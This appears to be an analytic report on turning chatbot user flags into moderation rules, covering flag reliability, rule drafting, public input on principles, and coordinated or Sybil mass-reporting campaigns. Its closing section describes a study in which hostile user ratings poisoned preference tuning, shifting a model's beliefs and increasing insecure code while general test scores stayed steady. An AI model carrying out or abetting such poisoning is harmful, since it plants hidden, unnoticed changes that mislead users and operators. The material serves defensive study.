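Users who volunteer feedback may also have stronger feelings than other users. *From customer survey feedback to software improvements* (2025) warns that a feedback button may attract mainly very positive or very negative opinions, because people click it when they have something to report.

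The most serious gap in user flags is harm that users do not notice. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used a classifier to search over 500,000 rated conversations with Anthropic's Claude for ones that could distort a user's beliefs, value judgments or actions. Users gave these conversations a thumbs-up more often than average, and did the same when the text suggested that they had already adopted a false belief. But ratings were well below average when users had acted on the chatbot's advice in ways that seemed untrue to their own values, and many of these users said they regretted what they had done.

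The classifier makes mistakes, and the ratings do not show how users would have judged a better answer. Still, the pattern makes sense because people can only report harm they notice. A parent has no reason to flag an answer that gives a plausible dose that is too high.

Weighting can partly correct for some groups flagging more than others. *Integrating Multi-Label Classification and Generative AI for Scalable Analysis of User Feedback* (2026), which analyses product surveys, uses "post-stratification raking". This method gives more weight to responses from underrepresented groups until the sample matches the known make-up of all users. It would help a chatbot operator if Germans flagged more than Brazilians, but not if the Germans who flag want different rules from the Germans who don't.

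For these reasons an operator should not read flags as votes. In the painkiller example, 350 accounts flagged the topic and 999,650 did not. The silent users might support either side, or might never have asked about painkillers. A random panel is a better way to find out what they want.

### How many flags are correct

Suppose users have 1,000,000 conversations with a chatbot, and 1,000 of them are harmful. Users flag 5% of the harmful conversations and 0.02% of the rest. These rates are invented, but the arithmetic applies to any rare problem.

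| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |
| Acceptable | about 200 | about 998,800 | 999,000 |
| Total | about 250 | about 999,750 | 1,000,000 |

Only 50 of about 250 flags, or about one in five, are correct. Users are 250 times more likely to flag a harmful conversation than an acceptable one, but acceptable conversations are 999 times as common.

Flags are still useful for choosing which conversations to review, because a flag raises the chance that a conversation is harmful from 0.1% to 20%. But they are too unreliable to trigger automatic changes. If the operator blocked every flagged answer, four out of five blocks would be mistakes, and 950 harmful conversations would remain.

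The share of correct flags also depends on how safe the chatbot already is. If engineers halve the number of harmful conversations to 500 and users behave as before, there will be 25 correct flags and still about 200 mistaken ones, so only one flag in nine will be correct.

Treating every thumbs-down as a report of harm would be worse. Users of the paper-review tool voted down 1% of the comments they saw. If chatbot users voted down acceptable conversations at the same rate, there would be nearly 10,000 mistaken reports alongside the 50 correct ones, so only one report in 200 would be correct.

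Agreement between users is strong evidence if they decide independently. Suppose two people receive the same answer and both flag it. At the original rates, an independent second flag raises the chance that the answer is harmful from 20% to about 98%. If the second person flagged it only because the first asked her to, the chance stays at 20%. An operator that counts flags without checking for independence will therefore trust a coordinated group far too much.

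### Learning from people who don't flag

Because flags are so scarce, operators look for implicit signals, which are clues in what users do when they aren't deliberately giving feedback. Nam and colleagues used a language model to classify the mood of each message that followed one of the chatbot's answers. It found a positive or negative reaction in about 8% of turns, more than 13 times as many as had a rating. Two of the researchers checked a sample by hand, and the model's labels matched theirs 75% of the time. An early version often mislabeled pasted error messages as anger.

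Other actions are just as easy to misread. The paper-review tool had a "resolve" button for marking a comment as dealt with. Users pressed it on 41% of the comments they had voted down but only 24% of those they had voted up, so some were probably using it to dismiss comments they disliked. Silence is ambiguous too. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) found positive feedback in only 1.25% of user messages and explains that satisfied users often leave without saying anything, but people who have given up do the same.

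One precaution is to discard unclear reactions. In *Learning through Discernment* (2026), a language model first decides whether a reaction is a clear verdict on the answer. Silence, sarcasm and thanks for the effort do not qualify. The model scores the answer only if the verdict is clear.

Positive feedback can also mislead moderation, because users may be satisfied with harmful responses. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) found that prompts that led to positive feedback were slightly more toxic than a random selection. If a user thanks a chatbot for writing an abusive message, that is not evidence that the chatbot should have written it.

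Gerard and Volkova (2026), in *Density-Guided Response Optimization*, go further and train a model on what a community tolerates, without asking anyone for a rating. Their method starts with posts and replies that a community has accepted, for example by upvoting them or continuing the discussion. As with a case store, software turns the texts into numbers and finds the 150 past posts most similar to a new one. It then compares a possible reply with the replies that those posts received:

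score(x) = log [ (1/150) × Σ exp(−d(x, xⱼ)² / 2σ²) ]

Here x is the possible reply, xⱼ is one of the accepted replies and d is the distance between them. The constant σ sets how quickly an accepted reply's influence falls with distance. A reply that closely resembles many accepted ones gets a high score. The method then pairs high-scoring replies with low-scoring ones and uses these pairs instead of human ratings for preference tuning.

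Gerard and Volkova tested the score on pairs of replies from seven Reddit communities. It picked the reply with more votes 57% to 72% of the time, depending on the community. Guessing would score 50%, and a model trained on human preferences scored 65% to 80%. The method tended to do better where a community's votes were less evenly split. Accuracy fell in every community when the software compared replies with a random selection from the whole community instead of with similar posts.

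These results come from public forums, where many people see each reply. Usually only one person sees a chatbot's answer, so the operator would have to guess from that person's behaviour whether they accepted it. The method could also reinforce what the chatbot already does. If the chatbot has always refused to give painkiller doses, the accepted replies to the nearest 150 questions will all be refusals, and an answer that gives the dose will score badly however much users want it.

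Gerard and Volkova warn against using the method across a whole platform. It leaves out members who stay silent and people who have left. It also reproduces harmful norms along with harmless ones, which is a particular concern because they applied it to eating disorder support communities. A coordinated group could also change what the model learns by engaging heavily with replies its members like.

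An operator can more safely use implicit signals to find conversations worth reviewing, which is how Nam and colleagues propose to use them. But this means analysing conversations that nobody reported, so the operator needs a stronger privacy justification than it does for flags.

### Prejudice in honest reports

Even accurate records of sincere complaints can lead to a bad rule. Microsoft's *Pattern 15C*, part of the company's guidance on designing AI products, recommends letting users flag each piece of output as inappropriate. It also warns that these reports can spread prejudice, and gives the example of people who find images of same-sex couples offensive. A filter trained on their flags would block such images for everyone. Checks for fake or coordinated accounts would not prevent this.

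Microsoft proposes creating a policy for acting on feedback, one that takes account of local social norms and reduces undesirable social biases. The operator can then judge each complaint against that policy instead of obeying the largest group. The two aims can conflict, however. Where most people disapprove of same-sex couples, the local norm is the bias, and Microsoft does not rank one aim above the other.

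An operator could settle the conflict with a fixed rule that the presence of a particular group is never a violation in itself. Reviewers could also change the group in a flagged answer and judge it again. If they would allow the same picture with a man and a woman instead, the complaint is about who is in the picture and should not count towards a stricter rule.

### What to store

A reviewer needs enough information to understand a flag and reproduce the problem, but every extra detail adds to the privacy risk. The following record is a reasonable compromise.

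| What to store | Why the operator needs it |
|---|---|
| The flagged answer or refusal, with as few earlier messages as possible | Reviewers need context to judge it |
| Whether the user reported a harmful answer or a wrong refusal | The two complaints call for opposite changes |
| The chosen reason and any comment | Software can sort by reason, and the comment may explain the problem |
| The versions of the chatbot and policy, the component that acted and the rule it applied | Engineers can reproduce the error and correct the right component |
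| Whether the user volunteered the flag or responded to a request | Response rates differ too much to combine the two |
| A code that stands for the account | Software can find repeated flags without using a name |
| The reviewer's decision | The operator can measure how many flags are correct and, if it uses trust weights, calculate them |

The system has to record the component and rule automatically. In a study by Gao and colleagues, some Reddit users asked a chatbot why it had blocked their request and got explanations that made no sense.

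The operator can remove duplicates by counting each account once per topic in a given period, while keeping the original number of flags as a possible sign of a campaign. In the painkiller example, this cuts the larger group's flags from 1,000 to 200, while the people who want doses still have 150. The larger group's share of the total falls from 87% to 57%. This stops people from gaining influence by clicking repeatedly, but the operator still can't tell whether the 200 accounts belong to 200 people.

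Fifty people may submit nearly identical flags because they all got the same bad answer, or because someone gave them a text to copy. Software should group these flags but keep each one, so that a reviewer can check whether each account had a real conversation before complaining.

### Protecting flagged conversations

Flagged conversations can be unusually private. The mother's report includes her child's weight and perhaps an illness, and the child has not agreed to share either. Before she sends it, the form should show her which messages the operator will receive and let her remove any that aren't needed. Some of the products that Frik and colleagues examined sent the report as soon as the user picked a reason, and some mobile versions had no privacy notice. The researchers' prototype thanked users and gave them a link to "unsend" the feedback.

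After a user sends a flag, the operator should confirm that it received the flag and explain what happens next, as Microsoft recommends. For a shared policy, that includes telling the user that the flag will not change the chatbot's answers immediately.

If the operator keeps nothing that identifies users, as with the paper-review tool, it cannot remove duplicate flags. A compromise is to replace each account name with a code computed from the name and a secret key. An account's code stays the same as long as the key does, but reviewers who lack the key cannot work out whose it is. The operator can change the key periodically to prevent long-term tracking, but it then loses the history that trust weights need.

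Software can also reduce the number of conversations employees read. Sharma and colleagues used a tool that groups conversations and summarizes each group, to study patterns without reading private chats. During development, they noticed that the summaries were not always faithful to the conversations. Reviewers should therefore check a few originals before acting on a summary. They should also remove names and other identifying details from anything they keep as an example, and delete the rest by a date the operator has told users in advance.

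## Turning flagged conversations into written rules

In the painkiller example, 150 people have reported that the chatbot refuses too often, and 200 accounts have reported that it answers too freely. Someone now has to write a rule and make several choices that the flags don't determine.

### From flags to a draft

The drafter can work in six steps: group similar flags, check the facts of a sample, name the harm, draft a rule with its exceptions, write examples that break the rule and examples that don't, and record which flags led to the rule. Every step gives someone influence over the result. Grouping the flags and wording the rule give the most, partly because they look like clerical work.

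The way flags are grouped affects which complaints get reviewed. Suppose the operator reviews a group of flags once 100 accounts have contributed to it, and 150 people object to refusals. If software sorts flags by type of complaint, those 150 pass the threshold. If it also sorts by drug, and 50 of them asked about paracetamol, 50 about ibuprofen and 50 about aspirin, none of the three groups is reviewed. A group of 200 accounts that all flagged answers about paracetamol would still pass. An engineer could therefore change which complaints are reviewed by changing the grouping, without expressing a view on painkillers. The operator can guard against this by trying more than one grouping and by having someone read a random sample of the flags that fell below the threshold.

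A reviewer then checks a random sample from each group, because picking the most striking flags could make either side look right. For the 200 accounts, she compares the doses the chatbot gave with those on the packaging. If the doses were wrong, the chatbot has an accuracy problem, and a rule about when to state doses will not fix it. If they were right, the account holders object to the policy itself. If she checks 20 flagged answers and finds no wrong doses, she can be 95% confident that fewer than about 14% of the group's flags concern a wrong dose. If she checks 60 and finds none, that limit falls to about 5%.

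The drafter names the harm by writing down who gets hurt and how. In this case, a parent could give a child too much paracetamol, or a parent with a feverish child could be unable to find out the right amount. If the drafter records only the first harm, every exception to the rule will look like it only adds danger.

A single word in the draft can then determine which side gets its way. If the chatbot "may" state a dose, it can keep refusing without breaking the rule, and the 150 people still won't get the dose information they wanted. "Should" gives them what they asked for. Vague words such as "inappropriate" leave the decision to the guard model, and so to whoever trained it.

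The test cases show what the wording means in practice, so whoever chooses them can make a bad rule look good. The drafter should write some cases that the rule should allow and some that it should stop, and decide which are which before running them. People on both sides of the dispute should be able to add their own.

Finally, the drafter records which flags led to the rule, which flags conflicted with it, and who chose the wording. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Behavior Specification Transparency* (2025), OpenAI keeps a public changelog and version history for its Model Spec. The same document lists no detailed specification for models from Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and three Chinese companies. A changelog lets outsiders see what changed and when, but to judge whether a small group captured the policy, they also need to know whose complaints prompted the change.

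### Two drafts of a painkiller rule

Suppose the drafter starts with the complaint about refusals and writes this:

*First draft: The chatbot should state the dose printed on the packaging of a non-prescription painkiller, unless the conversation mentions overdose or self-harm.*

It looks sensible until the drafter tries it on some borderline cases. They lead to a second draft:

*Second draft: The chatbot should state the dose printed on the packaging of a non-prescription painkiller, along with the daily maximum. It must withhold the dose if the user shows any sign of intending to harm themselves or someone else, or if the person taking the medicine has already reached the daily maximum. A question about avoiding an overdose, or a mention of self-harm in another context, does not count as such a sign on its own.*

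| Case | Right outcome | First draft | Second draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| A mother asks for the dose of children's paracetamol | State the dose | States it | States it |
| A man asks how much ibuprofen he can take without overdosing | State the dose | Withholds it | States it |
| A woman mentions a news story about self-harm, then asks about aspirin for her headache | State the dose | Withholds it | States it |
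| A man says he can't go on, then asks about the paracetamol in his cupboard | Withhold the dose and offer crisis support | States it | Withholds it |
| A father says his daughter has had the daily maximum and asks about another dose | Withhold the dose and send him to a pharmacist or doctor | States it | Withholds it |

The main fault in the first draft is the word "mentions". With that wording, the rule blocks the man who wants to avoid an overdose and misses the man in danger because he uses neither of the forbidden terms. The second draft bases the rule on intent instead, and adds a limit that the drafter had not thought of before writing the last case.

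The second draft fixes the problem but is more than three times as long, and guard models make more mistakes when rules have exceptions. The table shows only what each draft requires, so the operator still has to test whether its guard model gives the same answers. The operator should also keep the cases and rerun them whenever the rule changes.

Neither draft gives the 200 accounts what they want. Good drafting cannot settle that disagreement, but it can make the choice fairer. The operator should have someone write the opposing rule with equal care, perhaps one that sends people to a pharmacist unless they can't reach one. Whoever decides can then compare two finished rules instead of one finished rule and a set of complaints.

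### Rules that software writes

Drafting by hand is slow, and software can do much of it. Broadhurst, Safi and colleagues (2026), in *Lattice*, describe a system that writes guardrail rules from its own mistakes. It starts with conversations that carry a label, harmful or acceptable. A language model plays the user and continues each conversation for three turns, and the system checks whether any of its current rules triggers. It then compares the results with the labels and edits the rules:

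- If the rules missed a harmful conversation close to something they already cover, the system broadens the relevant rule. If no rule comes close, it writes a new one.
- If a rule caught an acceptable conversation, the system narrows it.
- It deletes rules that never trigger and merges rules that resemble each other.

After each round it calculates the F1 score. If the score has fallen, it goes back to the best set of rules so far.

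Broadhurst and colleagues tested this on ProsocialDialog, a collection of 58,000 conversations with safety labels. Lattice built its rules from 100 of them, going from 23 rules with an F1 score of 82% to six rules with a score of 93%. On 652 new conversations, half of them harmful, the six rules scored 91%, compared with 87% for NeMo Guardrails, 66% for Meta's guard model LlamaGuard, and 48% for a list of forbidden words. Building the rules took 46 minutes and cost about $20. The other systems did not learn from the 100 labelled conversations, so some of Lattice's lead may come from having seen how this dataset is labelled.

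The even split between harmful and acceptable conversations also makes the result look better than it is. The six rules caught 93% of the harmful conversations but, judging from the published scores, also about 10% of the acceptable ones. In the earlier example of a million conversations, 1,000 of them harmful, rules with the same error rates would stop about 930 harmful conversations and roughly 100,000 acceptable ones. Ordinary conversations may be easier to judge than the ones in the test, but an operator should measure this before using such rules to block anything.

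Lattice has a second stage for revising rules after release, when no labels are available. The system looks for conversations in which a general safety check triggers but none of its own rules does. It then generates harder variants of those conversations and revises the rules to handle them. On 100 conversations about ethics, it found eight gaps, generated 24 variants and made five changes. Its F1 score rose from 86% to 93%, but the published algorithm calculates both scores on the conversations in which it looked for gaps, so the gain may be smaller on new ones. The search also starts only from harmful conversations that the rules may have missed, so it would not start if the chatbot wrongly refused a mother's question about paracetamol.

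The test used no data from user flags, and feeding raw flags into the system would be a mistake. Most of the painkiller flags came from the 200 accounts. If those flags were used as labels, Lattice would probably write a rule against stating doses, and its score would rise because the rule would be tested against the same flags that prompted it. Reviewers therefore need to judge the flagged conversations first.

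The generated rules can also be hard to inspect. Broadhurst and colleagues print one that covers theft, harassment, underage vaping, withholding information from clients and unauthorised activities in prisons. It reads like several narrow fixes that the software merged. Their caption describes exclusions for educational and hypothetical discussions, but the printed rule contains none. An operator should read each generated rule in full before adopting it, and keep a record of which conversations led to each clause.

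### Asking the public for principles

Another approach is to ask people what the rules should be. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, did this for Constitutional AI, a training method in which a model learns to prefer answers that fit a written list of principles. For *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), Huang, Liao and colleagues recruited 1,002 American adults, a sample reflecting the country's age, gender, income and geography. They left out people who had never heard of generative AI, because a pilot without that filter had produced poor data.

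Participants used Polis, a website where people vote on short statements and add their own. Each had to vote on 30 statements, or on all of them if there were fewer, before adding one. They submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers then removed duplicates, nonsense, hateful remarks and irrelevant statements, which left 275. For example, they removed "The AI should report illegal activity" because the model had no way to report anything.

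To choose among the 275, software first sorted participants into two groups according to how they voted. It then multiplied the estimated share of each group that agreed with a statement:

score = (share of group A that agrees) × (share of group B that agrees)

The cut-off was a score of 0.723, which a statement reaches if about 85% of each group agrees. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that the process involves a kind of majority rule, in which the principles that most participants choose govern everyone. This is only partly right, because a statement that everyone in the larger group (708 people) supported and everyone in the smaller one (386 people) rejected would have scored zero despite having 65% support overall. But the objection does apply to minorities too small for the software to detect as a group.

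The researchers made several choices that affected the result. They set the cut-off so that the public constitution would contain 95 distinct ideas, the same number as Anthropic's existing one. If Anthropic's had been shorter, fewer public principles would have been included. Three people merged similar statements. The team then reworded each one as an instruction for training, so "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". Huang and colleagues are open about these choices and published the data, so others can try different ones.

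About half the ideas in the two constitutions overlapped. The public one put more emphasis on objectivity and on access for people with disabilities, and it described good behaviour more often than it prohibited bad behaviour. The team trained one model on each constitution and kept everything else the same. The models did equally well on language and mathematics tests, but the public model showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public model explained why the landing was real, while the other model refused to answer.

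Huang and colleagues left the model to resolve conflicts between the public principles and did not directly measure whether it followed each one. *C3AI* (2025) noted that this second question was still open. A rule about painkillers needs more detail than a general principle, since someone who wants a chatbot to be both helpful and safe could still vote either way on whether it should give doses.

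OpenAI's 2025 exercise on its Model Spec was closer to flagging, because participants reacted to specific answers. About a third of the participants lived in the United States, and all could read English. Each judged answers to 5 to 20 prompts on subjects on which people might reasonably disagree. Their rankings differed from the Spec mostly on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

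OpenAI turned these differences into draft rules in two ways. In the automated version, a reasoning model proposed changes to the Spec and kept those that brought the Spec's rankings closer to the participants'. In the human version, a researcher read the responses and proposed changes, and a model then checked whether participants' written reasons supported them. The researcher noticed, for example, that participants would want the chatbot to recognise indirect signs of suicidal intent. The automated version missed this, so it might also have overlooked the man with paracetamol in his cupboard. But the human method can handle fewer responses, and it gives one researcher much influence over what the public appears to have said.

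Internal reviewers also considered risks that participants weren't asked to weigh, such as mass political manipulation. According to LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), a secondary summary, OpenAI clarified how the Spec treats political content for a broad or unspecified audience, but declined to allow more tailored political content. Unlike the 2025 exercise, an earlier pilot asked about 1,000 people to review proposed rules as well as answers, as OpenAI reported in February 2025. The operator could send a draft rule back to the users whose flags prompted it and ask whether it fixes their problem.

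### A bot that its community can edit

In both of those projects, the company or its researchers kept control of the final text. In *Botender*, Kuo, Seering and colleagues (2026) gave that control to users. Botender is a bot for Discord, a chat platform on which each community has its own "server". Members write the bot's instructions in ordinary language. Each instruction has a trigger (when the bot should act) and an action (what it should do).

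When a member proposes a change on a website, the system opens a discussion thread on Discord. Other members can edit the proposal, but before saving an edit, they must see how the bot would behave in several test cases and vote on at least one. The system reruns saved cases after each edit so members can see if it has broken something else. By default, a proposal that gets three upvotes can go live, and a public edit history shows how it changed.

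The system generates most of these cases itself and aims for ones that make people reconsider. It looks for ambiguous phrases, wording that is too narrow, and effects that could harm the community, such as scaring off newcomers. For each problem, a language model picks out the phrase that causes it and writes a message to test that phrase. The bot replies, and another model checks whether the reply shows the problem. In the first painkiller draft, the first model might pick out "mentions" and write the message from the man who wants to avoid an overdose.

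Kuo and colleagues first had 90 people compare these cases with ordinary test cases for the same instructions. Most thought Botender's set revealed more ways to improve the bot. The researchers then had 31 members of six Discord servers use Botender for five days. They put 69 instructions into use and saved 800 test cases, 95% of which the system had generated. Of their edits to proposals, 59% responded to a specific case and 37% to a general concern. In one group, a proposal for a "gaslighting" bot lost support after members saw how dismissive its replies were.

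All but one participant wanted to keep using Botender, but each received $100 and had to create or edit a proposal every day, so the study does not show how many people would volunteer. The stakes were also low, as many of the instructions produced jokes or greetings. One told the bot to answer angry messages like a cowboy calming his horse. The bot could read only one message at a time. The generated cases did not test for conflicts between instructions, and an operator with many rules about medicines would need such tests.

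*It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* argues that writing prompts does not amount to community governance, a claim that Botender offers a way to examine. The paper reports no experiment of its own. It argues that moderators learn what a rule means by applying it and arguing over hard cases, and that they lose this knowledge when a model does the work. It also warns that communities may reword their rules to suit the model, until they can enforce only the norms it can handle. Because a model cannot take responsibility for a decision, the paper argues that it should only assist human judgment and that people need a way to contest its decisions.

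Botender avoids part of this criticism. Its users argued over cases, voted and could see who had changed what, so they did far more than write a prompt. As the paper predicts, they reworded instructions after seeing how the bot misread them. But some said the cases also helped them work out what they wanted, which suggests writing for a machine can improve a rule as well as distort it. Five days of use is too short to tell whether moderators would lose their skills.

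Other parts of the criticism still apply. Botender runs on OpenAI's GPT-4.1, so a community's instructions rank below whatever OpenAI has built into the model. Kuo and colleagues also describe no way to appeal an individual reply. The lack of one matters little when a bot tells jokes, but it would be a problem for a mother who needs to know a dose tonight and cannot wait for three upvotes.

The system also leaves administrators' existing power in place. Only a server's administrators can install the bot, and only they can use the channel for working on it unless they give others permission. One administrator wanted to remove instructions without anyone else's vote, which the settings would allow. On the largest server, which belonged to a student organisation, six of the 429 members took part, so three people could change how the bot treated the other 426.

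## How a small or coordinated group can steer the policy

The 200 accounts in the painkiller example are a tiny part of the chatbot's user base, but they make up a much larger share if the operator looks only at accounts that flagged the topic.

| What the operator counts | The group | Total | Group's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 200 | 1,000,000 | 0.02% |
| Accounts that flagged the topic | 200 | 350 | 57% |
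| Flags on the topic | 1,000 | 1,150 | 87% |

Limiting each account to one flag still leaves the group with a majority, but it makes a majority harder to get. At five flags each, 31 accounts could outnumber the 150 people who want doses, while the limit raises that to 151 accounts. That is still a small group to be able to change the answers a million people get, and it is large enough only because few other people flagged the topic.

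The group's share of the flags also depends on the period over which the operator counts them. Suppose the 200 accounts flag the topic every week for ten weeks, and a different 150 people report refusals each week. If the operator allows each account one flag a week, the group supplies 2,000 of the 3,500 flags, which is still 57%. If the operator counts each account only once over the ten weeks, the group supplies 200 of 1,700 flags, or 12%. However, the operator then takes longer to fix real faults, and the group can get round the limit by making new accounts.

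Whether a 57% share could lead to capture depends on the decision rule and on who owns the accounts. Suppose the operator has announced that everyone who flags a topic gets an equal say and that the majority wins. If the accounts belong to 200 people, the rule entitles them to 57% of the say, so their win isn't capture. If one person runs all 200, the same rule entitles her to one share in 151, or 0.7%, and she has about 86 times that. If the rule is meant to follow the wishes of all users, a count of flags can't establish that either side should win.

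### Five routes to capture

A group can gain excessive influence by coordinating real users, creating fake ones, flagging persistently, dominating the reviewers or pressuring the operator. The table lists the traces an operator might find and the innocent explanations the operator should rule out.

| Route | Possible traces | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Brigade | Established accounts flag one topic within hours, in similar words or after following the same link | An update caused the same fault for many people |
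| Sybil accounts | New accounts with little other use share devices or payment details and flag at regular intervals | A school or family shares equipment |
| Very active minority | The same accounts flag for months, in their own words and at different times | Conscientious users keep finding real faults |
| Reviewers with one outlook | Reviewers accept one side's complaints more often, while the flags themselves look normal | That side's complaints are better founded |
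| Pressure on the operator | A rule changes and no flags, tests or reviews explain why | The operator had to fix an urgent legal or safety problem |

A brigade is hard to recognise from individual accounts because each belongs to a real person with an ordinary history. The pattern appears only when the operator compares accounts. Coordination does not prove bad faith. A charity for people with epilepsy might ask its members to report a dangerous answer about seizures, and the charity might be right. The operator should check the answer but not treat 500 flags from the charity's members as 500 independent discoveries.

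Sybil accounts are easier to detect if they share a device, a payment card or an internet connection. A careful attacker can avoid these links, but doing so takes time and money. If the 200 accounts in the example turned out to share three payment cards, the chatbot's operator would have good reason to suspect that far fewer than 200 people were behind them.

An uncoordinated minority can have the same effect as a brigade just by caring more than everyone else. But heavy flagging is not evidence of abuse. *The Social World of Content Abusers in Community Question Answering* (2015) found that on Yahoo Answers, a website where people answered each other's questions, the number of reports a user filed was closely correlated with the number the site upheld. People who filed many valid reports also tended not to post abusive material. Yahoo Answers, however, had clear categories of abuse to check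 reports against. In a dispute about painkillers, where informed people disagree, very active users could be honest and accurate and still give the operator a distorted picture of what everyone else wants.

Reviewers can skew the policy even if the flags are representative. Suppose 30% of users want the chatbot to withhold doses, but 70% of the operator's large pool of reviewers do. If five randomly chosen reviewers vote their own views and the majority decides, they will choose to withhold doses 84% of the time. If the pool had the same mix of views as the users, they would do so only 16% of the time. This can happen without any reviewer acting in bad faith, and the reviewers may agree so often that their decisions look reliable.

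The operator can test whether reviewers favor one side by giving them equally well-founded complaints from both sides and comparing how many they accept from each. It can also ask outsiders to judge a sample of the same cases. Records of who stopped reviewing can help show whether objectors were forced out, as happened on the Croatian Wikipedia, where the administrators in control blocked or banned editors who objected.

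Pressure from an owner, an advertiser or a government may leave no trace in the flags. An advertiser could threaten to leave unless the chatbot stops discussing its product's side effects, and an employee could then change the rule and cite user complaints as the reason. Detecting this requires a record of who asked for each change. In a June 2026 decision about a disabled Instagram account, the Oversight Board (2026), which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, called for information on the role of any government request in reviewing or disabling an account. A chatbot operator could publish the same information about changes to its rules.

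An owner captures the policy if the operator tells users that a vote decides the matter and the owner secretly changes the result. Overruling users is not capture if the operator openly reserves the final decision for the owner.

### Mass reporting on social media

Most evidence on coordinated flagging comes from social networks, where people report other people's posts and accounts. *Meta's Adversarial Threat Report* (Gleicher, 2021) describes a network in Vietnam that falsely reported activists and other government critics to get them removed from Facebook. The network filed hundreds, and in some cases thousands, of complaints against its targets. The people behind it relied mainly on authentic and duplicate accounts, so it combined brigading with a Sybil attack. Many of them also ran fake accounts that impersonated their targets, then reported the real accounts as fake, according to Radio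 Free Asia's *Facebook removes accounts targeting critics of Vietnam's government*.

Meta calls this "mass reporting". Unlike this report, it uses "brigading" to mean posting or commenting together to harass or silence someone. Inquirer Technology's *FB cracks down on harmful real networks, using playbook against fakes* reports that in 2021 Facebook began applying its methods for dealing with fake-account networks to coordinated groups of real accounts. An operator that checks only whether each account belongs to a real person would miss such groups.

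The Stanford Internet Observatory's *Reporting for Duty* describes a similar network based in Pakistan, which Facebook suspended in August 2020. Its members used a browser extension to automate reports, shared direct links to the forms for reporting particular accounts, and offered tutorials on creating fake accounts. The network targeted critics of Islam and of the Pakistani government, along with some members of the Ahmadi religious minority. It claimed more than 200 successes, but the researchers could not confirm that its reports had caused the removals, and some of the removed accounts had clearly broken Facebook's identity rules anyway.

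Later cases suggest the practice has continued. In the second quarter of 2022, Meta removed a network of about 2,800 accounts, Groups and Pages in Indonesia for mass reporting, according to Social Media Today. Some groups mass-report for money. AlgorithmWatch's *The Insta-mafia* followed two criminal operations and says many more probably existed, based on the code and video tutorials available online.

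A dispute in Albania shows how hard it can be for outsiders to establish what happened. In summer 2026, dozens of Instagram accounts disappeared or lost features during protests against a luxury development on the coast. *Coordinated Digital Attacks Target Activists Documenting Albania’s Flamingo Revolution*, by the campaign group Repro Uncensored, attributes most of the cases it documented to repeated copyright complaints. The group says one person admitted being paid $1,800 in cryptocurrency to take down several accounts. According to the SafeJournalists Network's *Meta must urgently clarify recent restrictions affecting media and public-interest accounts*, Meta acknowledged removing some accounts by mistake but did not disclose whether coordinated reports had contributed. Babel's *Dozens of Instagram accounts blocked in Albania amid protests* reports that the prime minister and a company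 linked to the development denied involvement.

If Repro Uncensored is right that Meta's systems act on copyright complaints automatically, the attackers may not have needed a large group. A single complaint that triggers an automatic penalty can do more damage than many that wait for review. A chatbot operator should therefore check whether any type of report, such as one claiming a legal violation, bypasses review.

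In Serbia, attackers may have used Instagram's defence against fake accounts to get other users suspended. SHARE Foundation's *Instagram Sabotage* (2026) collected testimony from 20 users whose accounts Instagram had suspended. Many had suddenly gained large numbers of suspicious followers, and the foundation thinks this probably triggered automatic suspensions for "inauthentic behaviour". It has not proved this, and some users lost access without gaining followers, while at least one outlet kept its access despite gaining suspicious ones. The attacks typically began on Friday evenings, and at one news outlet as many as a third of the followers appeared to be in India. Most users eventually reached a human reviewer, who promptly restored their accounts.

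The same trick could work against honest flaggers. If fake accounts copied the complaints of the 150 people who want painkiller doses, an automatic filter might treat all the complaints as one campaign and discard them. An operator who detects coordination should therefore review the complaint itself and keep the genuine flags, even when fake ones resemble them.

In each of these cases, the attackers got a platform to misapply its existing rules to particular people, while the rules for everyone else stayed the same. This can seriously harm people who lose their accounts, but it is a failure of enforcement and doesn't meet the definition of capture.

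If a false report leads a chatbot to a wrong decision, and the operator saves that decision in a case store or uses it to train a classifier, the mistake can affect other users. *Collective Obfuscation and Crowdsourcing* (2022) distinguishes reports used to attack a person from "poison reports", which make it harder for a platform to tell true reports from false ones. Poison reports are the greater danger to a chatbot's shared policy because chatbot users usually have no other user's account to report.

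### Hostile feedback in training

If an operator uses ratings for preference tuning, a group can change the chatbot's answers without anyone approving a new rule. Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) tested this in *LLM Hypnosis*, using simulated feedback on models of about 7 billion parameters. Like an ordinary user, the attacker could choose what to ask and how to rate the answer, but could not write the answer or edit the training data. The researchers mixed the attacker's ratings with general feedback from a public dataset. In the main experiments, 200 of the 2,000 examples (10%) came from the attacker.

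In one experiment, an attack promoted a claim about an invented animal. The model chose this claim in 5% of multiple-choice tests before training and in 51% or 65% afterwards, depending on the version of the attack. Its score on a test of general ability hardly changed, so an operator that checked only that score would not have noticed the attack.

The attack's success depended more on the number of hostile examples than on their share of the data. In tests with false financial news, the model chose the false answer 34% of the time before the attack and 73% of the time after it, when 100 hostile examples were mixed with 10,000 ordinary ones. Hillel and colleagues suggest that the hostile examples all shift the model in the same direction, while most ordinary feedback concerns other subjects and does not counteract them.

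If this explanation is right, millions of ratings of recipes and homework help would do little to protect the painkiller rule. The 150 people who want doses might offer some resistance because their feedback is about the same topic. The experiments don't show how much, since they included no group of honest users who disputed the attacker's claim.

The effects were much weaker when the models wrote their own answers. With up to 5,000 training examples, as many as 40% of them hostile, the models went back to their earlier answers about the invented animal and the false news. In a preliminary test with 10,000 examples, half of them hostile, they gave the attacker's answer 16% of the time. An operator would probably notice if half its feedback came from one campaign.

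Insecure code was an exception. With the standard 200 hostile examples, the model wrote code with a particular security flaw in 60% of open-ended tasks, compared with 53% in the multiple-choice version. Hillel and colleagues think it is easier to reinforce something a model already does than to teach it a new fact. Chatbots can already refuse or answer medical questions, so a change in moderation might resemble the code experiment more than the one about the animal. This is a guess, because the study tested facts and code, not moderation rules.

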